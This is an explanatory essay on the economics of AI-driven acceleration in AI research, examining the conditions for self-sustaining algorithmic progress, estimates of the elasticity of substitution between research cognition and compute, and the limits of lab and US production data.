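In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to a lab's research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms faster. Algorithmic efficiency, A, rises as a given level of capability takes less training compute. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the loop raises the growth rate of A while human labour and compute stay fixed.

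Write K for AI capabilities and F for research effort. Let ε_KA be the percentage rise in K from a 1% rise in A, and ε_FK the percentage rise in F from a 1% rise in K. In the notation of Whitfill and Wu's equation for algorithmic progress, dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ, the condition is

φ + λ × ε_FK × ε_KA > 1

This resembles the earlier condition for an explosion, φ + s∞λ > 1, but it uses today's values instead of values at infinity. The exponents don't have to stay constant either. If φ is below 1, the condition becomes a product of three terms:

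[λ/(1 − φ)] × ε_FK × ε_KA > 1

The first term, the return to research, compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. The other two measure how much research effort responds to capabilities and how much capabilities respond to better algorithms.

If algorithms have been improving at a steady rate, we can estimate the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), by dividing that rate, g_A, by the growth rate of research effort, g_F. This works because the rate is steady only if the boost from rising effort, λ × g_F, offsets the drag from ideas getting harder to find, (1 − φ) × g_A.

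Research effort combines people, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Its growth can be measured as the average growth of these inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. These weights work because a lab that minimises costs gets the same progress from an extra dollar whichever input it buys. With constant returns to scale, 1% more of an input that makes up 40% of spending therefore raises research effort by about 0.4%. This calculation doesn't need σ. Two labs with the same spending shares today and the same input growth get the same answer, even if one has σ = 0.5 and the other σ = 2.

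### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a score about 15 points higher. They define K so that one point multiplies it by e, about 2.7, which makes ε_KA about 6.5. They put the return to research at 1. The condition then requires ε_FK to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

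Their rough estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI added nothing to productivity then and multiplies it by four now, the average gain per point is (ln 4)/16. The table lists the inputs behind the two figures, and its last column shows the result when one input at a time is changed.

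| Input | Value used | Basis | Effect of another value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | A 2024 study of pretraining | 10-fold, a 2026 estimate, lowers the threshold to 7% |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 3-fold | Staff and experimental compute each grow about 3-fold, but their spending shares are unknown | 5-fold raises the threshold to 23% |
| Response of capabilities to algorithms | 6.5 | The response to training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect | Half the response raises the threshold to 31% |
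| Productivity gain from AI in early 2025 | None | Inconclusive studies | Any gain by then lowers the 9% |
| Productivity gain from AI in 2026 | 4-fold | Reports by Anthropic's own engineers | 2-fold lowers the 9% to 4% |

The first row alone could reverse the result, since a threshold of 7% is below the estimated gain of 9%. But that estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely to be an overestimate, and the 349 technical workers METR surveyed reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold gain also applies to people's work, but research needs experiments too. If cognition accounts for a third of research and σ is 1, making people four times as productive speeds up research by a factor of only 1.6, or 3% per point.

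Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so a 16-point average may also understate the gain at today's margin. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. On a logarithmic scale, if half of the fourfold gain came with the last four points, each of those points added about 17%. In a note on the paper, they call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft.

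Cost shares offer another way to estimate ε_FK. Work on the trade-off between training and inference compute suggests that one more index point is worth as much as 15–30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running them gives ε_FK. No lab publishes that share, but even if AI did all the thinking in a lab, and thinking took a third of the budget, each point would raise research effort by only 5–10%. Such a lab wouldn't sustain an acceleration with its other inputs unchanged.

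This calculation leaves out two effects that could change the answer. First, better algorithms can make AI researchers cheaper to run. If running costs fall in step with training costs, the left-hand side of the condition rises from 0.33–0.65 to 0.66–0.98, still below the required 1. Cunningham and colleagues model this feedback loop in an appendix but suspect that it is weak for now. They cite a METR test on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. AI agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. The agents' results come from a single run.

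Second, more capable AI might choose better experiments. If experiments take two-thirds of the budget, each index point would have to make them 8–16% more informative for the three-term condition to hold.

### When the elasticities change

An acceleration that sustains itself today can still stop later. If experiments become a bottleneck, extra capability adds less to research effort, and ε_FK falls at a rate that depends on σ. For example, if cognition's share is one-third and σ = 0.7, a 1% increase in cognition lowers that share by about 0.29%.

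Cunningham and colleagues call the percentage change in an elasticity, per 1% rise in another variable, a superelasticity. They use it to separate accelerating algorithms from accelerating capabilities. If ε_KA shrinks as algorithms improve, algorithmic efficiency could grow ever faster while capabilities did not. For capabilities to accelerate, the three-term product plus an extra term must exceed 1:

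extra term = [1/(1 − φ)] × (d ln ε_KA / d ln A)

Their best guess is that this superelasticity is close to zero, because the capabilities index has risen almost in a straight line against the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. That evidence covers a far wider range than most estimates of σ. But it concerns compute, and better algorithms may not have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others showing that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. They give an extreme example in which T is training compute and

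K = min(A, T) × T

While A is below T, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capabilities by 1%, but once A passes T, further improvements have no effect on capabilities. A lab that measured ε_KA just before A reached T would find it constant.

Labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute, and a lab with fixed compute could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Existing estimates of the return to research have a similar problem. Chan and colleagues warn that these estimates come from years of rapid compute growth and may overstate what research would achieve if compute grew slowly. So even a measurement of today's response has to separate the effect of research from the effect of the compute growth that came with it.

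Capabilities may also improve at different rates. AI systems could keep getting better at optimising algorithms, which are easy to test, while a shortage of data holds back the broader abilities that matter to the economy. The paper therefore gives broad capabilities their own superelasticity.

Its clearest example of a temporary acceleration, or "growth spurt", involves two processes that are both necessary for training a model. AI improves the second process but not the first. If their compute costs add, overall efficiency A depends on the two efficiencies as follows:

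1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each process initially uses half of the compute. Making the second one ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed to 55% of its original level, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even a perfect second process could only double it. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the tenfold improvement it adds only 0.09%. The superelasticity of this response falls from −0.5 towards −1, and the spurt stalls unless AI also starts to improve the first process. The formula for overall efficiency is a CES function with σ = 0.5, so the usual ceiling for σ below 1 also applies to the lab's algorithms.

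A spurt can also end because the process that AI improves is already close to its limit. If the low-level programs that run on a chip use 50% of its capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in speeding up inference, and less with new model architectures. They suggest recording which kinds of algorithms benefit most from AI. These records could help labs recognise a spurt before it ends.

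### Experiments and surveys inside the labs

The most direct way to measure how labour and experiments combine would be a randomised trial. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give teams random amounts of research labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour to make it cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

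The managers' answers could reveal the current elasticities and returns to scale, but probably not σ, because one doubling speeds up research by nearly the same amount at σ = 0.7 as at σ = 1. The survey would still help test the condition for acceleration, which depends on the elasticities.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* is a forerunner of the survey and the source of the five employees' guesses about 900 times as much cognitive labour. Interviewers started from a real project that had lasted at least a month and asked how much faster it would have gone with the extra labour. Managers should find a doubling much easier to imagine, because many have seen their teams or compute budgets double.

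Ho and Whitfill also want labs to randomly assign compute budgets to researchers. They propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would show how far small experiments can replace big ones. A third set of experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better data. They don't expect experiments to settle the debate. Testing an algorithm at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

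METR (2026) tried to compare software developers' productivity with and without AI, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Losing them probably made the estimated benefit too low. Testing the condition for acceleration requires comparing a better AI model with a slightly worse one, rather than AI with no AI. Such a trial might lose fewer participants, since everyone would get some AI help.

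As of early December 2026, no lab appears to have published a randomised trial of labour and compute, or the proposed survey of managers. The nearest study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. On eight AI research tasks, a model or a person designed the experiments and the same coding agent ran them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip, and the study compared how much of that time the models and people needed to reach a given score.

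Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is evidence that more capable AI can get more out of scarce experiments, an effect the cost-share calculation leaves out. Unlike the economic data on σ, which cover increases in the number of researchers, this evidence is about increases in their quality.

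But the study didn't vary the number of researchers or the compute budget, so it can't provide an estimate of σ. The tasks had quick feedback and ran on a single chip, unlike trials near the frontier. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, which Jaffe and Sherburn caution isn't the same as needing half as many chips. The models' final scores relative to the experts' also rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

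### Detecting the start of an acceleration

Faster progress alone doesn't show that the condition holds. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text from its own codebase. The models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. AI feedback could produce such a break, but the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that two years of delayed human research and a rapid catch-up in training compute could also explain it.

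Anthropic's curve for the same kind of loss has since appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). More such data would help, but a loss curve alone can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more compute, and it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a different model, in which progress amplifies itself if the feedback from AI outweighs the growing difficulty of research. A lab could cross the threshold before anyone noticed faster progress, or progress quickly without crossing it. The feedback can also weaken again as ideas get harder to find. A lab would therefore have to estimate the feedback itself over several generations of models, as Cunningham and colleagues also recommend.

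Even if we knew the threshold had been crossed, we would know little about how fast the acceleration would be. In Burtsev's model, the time between an improvement and its use in a successor system limits the speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches the related conclusion that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time each pass through the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

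How far the acceleration goes depends on elasticities that nobody can measure yet. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* can derive a long-run result because it assumes a value for σ and holds its elasticities constant. Cunningham and colleagues avoid these assumptions and conclude that progress might speed up and then fizzle out, but that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

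Suppose a lab measures cognition's share at 0.5 and finds that each 1% improvement in algorithms supplies 1% more cognition but makes further ideas 0.4% harder to find. Progress then accelerates until the share falls to 0.4. If σ stays at 0.7, that happens once cognition has grown 2.6-fold. If σ is 0.9, it takes 38-fold growth, and if σ is 0.95, about 2,200-fold. At σ = 1, the share never falls, so the acceleration continues for as long as ideas get harder to find at the same rate.

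## Whether data from a narrow range can show how the elasticity changes

The elasticity of substitution (σ) may rise as cognition becomes abundant because labs adopt new methods, or it may fall because they run out of work that needs few experiments. Either change would probably begin as a slight trend at today's input ratios. If economists could measure that trend, forecasters could extend it to higher ratios instead of assuming that σ stays constant. Economists have tried to measure such a trend for capital and labour, for which there is far more data than for AI research.

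### Where the constant came from

The CES function comes from *Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency* (1961), by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. They had data on 24 manufacturing industries in 19 countries, from the United States to India. Within each industry, they compared output per worker with wages across countries. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line:

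ln(output per worker) = a + b × ln(wage)

Where wages are high, firms use more capital per worker, and each worker produces more. If wages equal the marginal product of labour and returns to scale are constant, the slope b equals σ. Because a straight line has a constant slope, the four economists derived the production function with a constant σ.

σ was therefore constant because the chosen line was straight. A line straight on ordinary scales would generally have given a σ that changes with the wage. With at most 19 points per industry, a slightly curved line could have fitted about as well.

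The CES function was also mathematically attractive. Solow had already used a version of it as an illustration in 1956, and Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, discusses it as a case of multiple simultaneous discovery. Its repeated discovery is unsurprising, since it was a natural next step after the Cobb–Douglas function, but that is little evidence that real inputs have a constant elasticity. Kemal (1981), in *Substitution Elasticities in the Large-Scale Manufacturing Industries of Pakistan*, found instead that σ depended significantly on the ratio of capital to labour, so estimates from a CES function were generally biased.

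### Functions in which σ changes

Economists have several functions that let σ vary, and each goes wrong in a different way far from the data. The most popular is the translog function, which Christensen, Jorgenson and Lau introduced in 1973. With experiments held fixed, it is the same formula as the extension of Hulten's theorem that gave a research pace of 4% of today's after a millionfold increase in cognition. A translog can match the level, slope and curvature of any smooth production function at one point, but as Growiec and Muck note, it is only a local approximation.

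Cognition's share in this function is

s = s₀ + s₀(1 − s₀)(1 − 1/σ₀) ln r

where r is the input ratio, and s₀ and σ₀ are cognition's share and the elasticity at today's ratio. The share follows a straight line in the logarithm of the ratio, so it must eventually leave the range from 0 to 1. With equal starting shares and σ₀ = 0.7, the share reaches zero at an input ratio of about 106, when research is 3.2 times as fast as today. After that, adding researchers slows research down. The function also has no separate parameter for drift. Once the data have settled σ at today's ratio, the algebra forces it down to zero by a ratio of 106, whatever the inputs are.

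Revankar proposed a function in 1971 whose elasticity is linear in the input ratio:

σ = 1 + (σ₀ − 1)r

In this function, σ can never cross 1. If it starts above 1, it rises without limit as the ratio of cognition to experiments grows. If it starts at 0.7, it falls to zero when the ratio reaches 3.3, where research peaks at about 1.5 times today's pace. The function has no useful interpretation beyond that point. The result also depends on which input is the numerator. If σ is instead linear in experiments per unit of cognition, it climbs from 0.7 towards 1, and a millionfold increase in cognition makes research about 320 times as fast. For the first doubling of cognition, the two versions make research 1.36 and 1.39 times as fast.

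Growiec and Muck designed their own functions partly to avoid such problems. In the simplest, σ changes by ψ% (psi) whenever the input ratio rises by 1%:

σ = σ₀ × r^ψ

A Cobb–Douglas function has constant shares, a CES function has a constant σ, and this function has a constant ψ. It is called "isoelastic" because one quantity responds to another with a constant elasticity. The function also has versions in which σ depends on the inputs' relative shares of income, their relative marginal product, or other variables. In some versions, including the simplest, σ can cross 1, so two inputs can be complements at one ratio and substitutes at another.

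These functions remain economically sensible over a much wider range than a translog does. But a forecaster who uses one assumes that ψ is constant instead of σ, and nobody has tested that assumption at extreme ratios either.

### What the US record shows

Growiec and Muck fitted six versions to quarterly data on US business from 1948 to 2013 and rejected the CES function in favour of each one. They found that σ rises with effective capital per worker, which is capital per worker adjusted for technology that makes labour more productive. In most of their estimates, σ stayed around 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s and then declined as effective capital per worker fell.

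This is some of the best evidence that σ isn't constant, but it comes from a very narrow range. Capital per worker roughly tripled over those 65 years, while labour-saving technology grew at about the same pace. The highest level of effective capital per worker was therefore only about 40%, or half a doubling, above the lowest.

The table extends some of Growiec and Muck's fits far beyond that band by putting their estimates into the formulas. It shows output, relative to its average over the period, as effective capital per worker rises and labour stays fixed. Growiec and Muck make no such forecast themselves.

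| Function | Output after one doubling | σ after one doubling | Output at a millionfold ratio | σ at a millionfold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES | 1.24 | 0.76 | 3.4 | 0.76 |
| σ depends on relative income shares | 1.25 | 1.00 | 83 | 1.00 |
| σ depends on relative marginal product | 1.25 | 1.22 | 77,000 | 9.2 |
| σ depends on effective capital per worker | 1.25 | 1.24 | 110,000 | 5,800 |

The last three functions fit the US data about equally well, and Growiec and Muck say that no version is strongly or robustly preferable. Yet the functions' predictions for a millionfold ratio differ by a factor of more than 1,000. An elasticity of 5,800 isn't believable for any pair of inputs, so the drift in the last row must slow down at some ratio, but the data don't show which one.

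For AI research, the opposite direction matters more. Forecasters who borrow these estimates usually let labour stand for cognition and capital for experiments. More cognition per experiment then corresponds to less capital per worker, and σ would fall. Under the function in the last row, unlimited labour could raise output only about 2.5-fold, compared with 31-fold under the fitted CES function. In the two rows above it, σ reaches zero once labour has grown only 1.3-fold or 3.7-fold relative to effective capital. Taken literally, the US trend supports the view that substitution gets harder as cognition becomes abundant, but like the manufacturing estimate of 0.7, it has to be extrapolated from factories to research.

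Even the direction of the drift in σ is uncertain. With the simplest of their three estimation methods, Growiec and Muck found the opposite sign for three of the six versions. They attribute this to short-run fluctuations, and the opposite sign disappeared when they adjusted labour for workers' skills. They also cite Cantore and colleagues, who used short-run variation in US data and found that σ rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 over the post-war period.

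Specialists also disagree about the level of σ. In *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two weaknesses in method. If specialists can disagree by 0.6 about the average, they are unlikely to agree on a trend of a few hundredths.

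### Four functions and one doubling

A trend of a few hundredths can be enough to reverse a forecast. Suppose cognition and experiments start with equal shares, and σ is 0.7 today but rises slowly with the input ratio:

σ = 0.7 × r^0.1

After one doubling, σ is 0.75. Now suppose instead that σ is 1.25 today and falls equally slowly:

σ = 1.25 × r^(−0.1)

After one doubling, it is 1.17. To find the speed-up in research, start with the odds of cognition's share. For an isoelastic function with equal starting shares, they are

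s/(1 − s) = r × exp[−(1 − r^(−ψ))/(ψσ₀)]

Adding up s over the logarithm of the ratio, as before, gives the speed-ups in the table, with experiments held fixed.

| Input ratio | σ = 0.7 throughout | σ rises from 0.7 | σ = 1.25 throughout | σ falls from 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 13 | 96 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 2,200 | 42,000 | 41 |

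After one doubling, each drifting function gives a speed-up within 0.2% of its constant partner's. After twenty doublings, the forecast with rising σ is more than 400 times its constant partner's, and the forecast with falling σ is about a thousandth of its partner's.

When σ rises from 0.7, it passes 1 at an input ratio of about 35. By then cognition's share has dropped to 33%, but it recovers and reaches 96% at a ratio of a million. When σ falls from 1.25, it passes 1 at a ratio of only 9, and cognition's share then shrinks towards zero, so research hardly speeds up after about a 40-fold gain. In the two-firm model of remote and on-site work, a high elasticity at the start similarly gave no sign of a later limit.

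An economist who measured σ perfectly over the first doubling would find complements in one case and substitutes in the other. If σ then kept drifting, the case that started with complements would end up with the far larger speed-up. Knowing whether σ is above or below 1 today therefore isn't enough to rank the two forecasts.

The size of the drift matters as much as its direction. If ψ is 0.05 instead of 0.1, a millionfold increase in cognition speeds up research by a factor of about 41 instead of 2,200. A useful forecast would therefore require an estimate of ψ accurate to within a few hundredths. Growiec and Muck's estimate for the corresponding US function is 0.64, with a standard error of 0.30, even with 65 years of quarterly data.

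### Substitution or better technology

Because output responds so little to σ, economists normally infer σ from how each input's share of spending shifts when the input ratio changes. But shares can also shift because technology improves one input more than the other (biased technical change).

Suppose a lab's ratio of cognition to experimental compute doubles over a few years, while cognition's share of spending falls from 50% to 45%. The lab's accounts are consistent with very different values of σ, depending on how technology changed. If technology stayed the same, σ is about 0.78. If better software let each unit of compute do the work of 1.64 units, the ratio of effective inputs rose only 1.22-fold, and σ is 0.5. If each unit of compute did the work of three, the effective ratio of cognition to compute fell by a third, and σ is 2.

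Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that this problem is general. Stewart and Li's *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?* quotes their statement that the same data could come from a production function with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points". This is true even if an economist knows the whole history of output, inputs and prices in one economy. More years of data don't help unless the economist also assumes something about how technology changed.

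The result applies to drift as well as to the level of σ. Since the elasticity is arbitrary at every observed point, the same data can be explained by a constant σ with an uneven bias in technology or by a changing σ with a steady bias. Growiec and Muck choose the second explanation. Their main estimates assume that all technical change makes labour more productive, at a steady rate of about 1.8% a year. Their findings hold when they let that rate vary. But when they also allow technology to change the productivity of capital, σ moves closer to 1 and the drift moves closer to zero, often losing statistical significance. These estimates also imply that capital becomes less productive over time, which Growiec and Muck find puzzling and suspect may actually reflect falling investment. Their rejection of the CES function therefore depends partly on a common assumption about technology.

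Some economists are more hopeful. In *Identifying the elasticity of substitution with biased technical change*, McAdam, Willman and Leon-Ledesma tested estimation methods on simulated data, where they knew the true answer. They could recover both σ and the bias by estimating the production function together with the conditions for cost-minimising choices of inputs. This is consistent with the 1978 theorem because the method adds the assumptions the theorem requires, including a constant σ. The method doesn't always work outside simulations. Stewart and Li applied a similar one to Canadian data from 1961 to 2012 and found several sets of parameters that each fitted better than any nearby values. They couldn't convincingly separate substitution from technology.

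A better solution is to find price changes unrelated to technology. Oberfield and Raval (2021) state that identifying σ requires such changes, and they use differences in local wages. The country comparisons behind the original CES function probably don't meet this requirement, since countries with high wages also tend to have better technology. Such comparisons would otherwise be useful, because countries differ far more in capital per worker than one country does over time. Growiec and Muck report that comparisons between countries tend to give a σ of 1.2 to 1.3, while US data over time and across firms give 0.6 to 0.8. A σ that varies with the capital ratio could explain the gap, but so could differences in technology.

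### Fast drift and slow drift

Suppose an economist has solved the problem of technology and has clean data, but only over one doubling of the input ratio. Fast drift in σ would be easy to see, since σ would rise from 0.7 to 1.4 within the data if ψ were 1. But drift that fast can't go on for long, because twenty doublings would take σ to about 700,000. A forecaster who found it would know that σ isn't constant and would still have to guess where the change stops.

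Slow drift in σ is more troublesome, because it could plausibly continue for twenty doublings but is almost undetectable in the first. If σ is constant, plotting relative prices against the input ratio on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. If σ rises from 0.7 with ψ = 0.1, the line bends, but over one doubling the price in the middle is only 0.8% below a straight line drawn between the ends, and ordinary noise in prices would hide that. Over a thousandfold range the gap is 46%, which would show up even in a rough study.

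Collecting more observations from the same range is a slow way to make up for its narrowness. With the same number of observations and the same noise, shrinking the range from ten doublings to one makes the slope of the line ten times less certain and the bend a hundred times less certain. An economist would need about ten thousand times as many observations to recover the lost precision on the bend.

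Widening the range would be much more effective, and a lab might not need abundant AI researchers to do it. If returns to scale are constant, only the ratio of the inputs matters, so a lab could study a ratio of researchers to compute 1,000 times the usual one by giving a team a thousandth of the usual compute per researcher. If it assigned budgets at random to teams with the same tools, differences in technology wouldn't bias the result. Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll, which asked researchers to guess their pace with a tenth of the compute, was an informal version of this.

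The assumption of constant returns is the weak point. A team with a thousandth of the compute can run only very small trials, and some findings about AI models appear only at large scale. Its researchers might therefore look less productive than they would in a lab with as many thinkers per experiment but enough compute for large runs. The trial would then understate what abundant cognition could achieve, and the lab running it would have to separate the effect of the input ratio from that of experiment size.

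## What the record of AI laboratories shows

The ratio of inputs at AI labs has already changed far more than it has anywhere in the data on capital and labour. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If σ could be estimated from this history, forecasters would have evidence covering a dozen or more doublings of the input ratio instead of one.

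### Two estimates from four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Most come from OpenAI and DeepMind because the other two labs are younger.

They fit a line whose slope is σ if labs minimise costs:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Each lab has its own constant, so the regression compares each lab with itself across years.

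Labs publish only some of these numbers. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include sales and operations staff. Financial statements give wages at DeepMind and at OpenAI in its early years, and Whitfill and Wu took the other wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rate for the chips each lab was probably using.

Research compute is the most roughly estimated variable. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. To estimate research compute for every lab in every year, Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

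The result is σ = 2.58, which would make thinking and compute strong substitutes. But a unit of compute may not be the right measure of an experiment. As models grow, researchers may need larger trials to learn anything useful about them. So Whitfill and Wu also counted near-frontier experiments, which are trials large enough, relative to the biggest current training run, for their results to carry over to that scale. The number a lab can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute, T. The regression becomes

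ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T

The estimated σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the lab can also run more near-frontier experiments.

The table shows the two estimates for different parts of the data, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data | Firm-years | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
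|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| From 2020 | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |

The contrast appears in every row, so no single lab or year explains it. The standard errors in the table leave out errors in the data. Including these raises the full-sample standard errors to 0.66 and 0.42. A 95% range for the near-frontier estimate then extends to about 0.7, so even this result doesn't rule out the manufacturing estimate.

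### Why the definition of an experiment reverses the answer

The same accounts can support both answers, as in this hypothetical lab. Over several years, its training compute and research compute each grow 1,000-fold, its staff grows fivefold, wages stay the same, and the price of compute falls to one-eighth of its initial level.

A unit of raw compute costs one-eighth as much as before, and the lab uses 200 times as much compute per researcher, so σ measured in raw compute is ln 200/ln 8, or about 2.5. A near-frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 125 times as much, and the lab can run only as many as before. The number of researchers per experiment has risen fivefold, so σ measured in near-frontier experiments is ln 5/ln 125, or one-third.

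Spending on experiments has risen 25-fold relative to wages under both definitions, but experiments became cheaper under one and more expensive under the other. If they became cheaper, the lab chose to buy far more of them, which suggests that experiments and labor are substitutes. If they became more expensive, the lab paid the higher price because it couldn't easily manage with fewer, which suggests that they are complements.

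The near-frontier estimate also depends heavily on the assumed ratio of research to training compute. Whitfill and Wu fix that ratio at one-third, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it did. If the invented lab's research compute had grown only 100-fold, its near-frontier experiments would have become ten times scarcer, and σ would be 0.81 instead of 0.33.

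With the ratio of research compute to training compute fixed, a regression that holds training compute constant also holds research compute constant, so compute per employee can change only through headcount. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount hardly responded to the price of labour relative to compute. This is weak evidence about substitution in experiments, especially when the headcount includes salespeople.

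Other evidence casts doubt on the one-third figure itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, which is a ratio of nine rather than one-third. The two sources may classify compute differently, and an error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect σ. But nobody has shown that the ratio stayed the same.

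Whitfill and Wu give one statistical argument for treating near-frontier experiments, rather than raw compute, as the input. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate enormously. However, chips became cheaper and training runs became larger in the same years, so 27 observations can't separate the two trends well. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

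### Thirteen years in which both inputs stayed useful

One commenter estimated that experimental compute had grown by eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet and research labour by three or four, and used those figures to argue against the CES function. If the two inputs substitute poorly for each other, growth that uneven should have made extra compute nearly worthless, but labs still want more of both.

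Suppose compute per researcher has grown 10,000-fold since 2012 and σ is 0.7. By the share formula, the ratio of compute's share to researchers' share should then have fallen by a factor of about 50. If compute's share is two-thirds today, it must have been 99% in 2012, so hiring more researchers then would have achieved almost nothing. The commenter finds this hard to believe, and points out that cheaper chips should also have led labs to spend a shrinking part of their budgets on compute.

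Lower elasticities fit the record much worse. Both inputs can keep shares between 10% and 90% only while the input ratio changes by a factor of up to about 7 if σ = 0.3, or about 28,000 if σ = 0.7. So if raw compute is the right input, the record is very hard to reconcile with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the wider economy, but only somewhat hard to reconcile with the manufacturing estimate.

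In a comment on Forethought's article, Whitfill replied that a change in the ratio of compute to labour is, by itself, only weak evidence about the elasticity of substitution, σ. Compute has become far cheaper relative to labour, and unless the two inputs are perfect complements, labs should respond by using more compute per researcher. We can estimate σ only by comparing the change in the ratio with the change in relative prices.

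The commenter's argument about budgets still holds despite this reply, because a budget reflects both price and quantity. If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls about 90-fold in 13 years. With steady wages, a 10,000-fold rise in compute per researcher then implies a σ of about 2, close to Whitfill and Wu's result for raw compute. However, this estimate relies on largely the same evidence as theirs, and it also assumes that a unit of compute is as useful for research today as it was in 2012.

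Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought article, accepted the objection to a CES function in raw compute and said it pushed ρ further above −0.2. But he thinks the objection applies less to near-frontier experiments, which he defines as those using 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. The number a lab can run may have fallen a little over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than labs' total compute. Over the same period, cognitive labour grew perhaps 100-fold, or tenfold after allowing for diminishing quality and duplicated effort.

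On these guesses, the input ratio has risen about tenfold. At ρ = −0.4, that would lower cognition's share from about 56% to one-third, leaving both inputs useful. It would also explain why labs spend so much on compute even as chips get cheaper, since they have to buy more to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

### One slow researcher and one abacus

The commenter also tested the ceiling argument by applying it to imaginary labs in the past. One lab has today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who has average ability and thinks ten times more slowly than a normal employee. Bob could take ρ = −0.4, assume equal starting shares and conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make research only a few times as fast. Real labs already exceed Bob's research speed by far more than that.

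In another example, a lab has today's staff but only a person with an abacus for computing. By the same calculation, modern chips could make its research only a few times faster. The commenter asks why anyone should trust the formula from today's starting point when it would have ruled out progress that actually happened.

Davidson replied that equal starting shares would clearly be wrong in both worlds. More chips would be worth almost nothing to Bob, who can't use the ones already in the lab, and neither would extra researchers be worth much to the lab with the abacus. Today's labs pay high salaries and want more chips, which suggests that neither input is a hard bottleneck yet.

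The numbers support Davidson's reply. Suppose σ is 0.7, shares are equal today and a real lab has 10,000 times as much cognition as Bob. Cognition's share in Bob's lab is then about 98%, and the ceiling is about 10,000 times Bob's pace rather than a few times. So the test shows that equal shares are the wrong assumption for Bob's lab, but not that σ varies or that the CES function is wrong.

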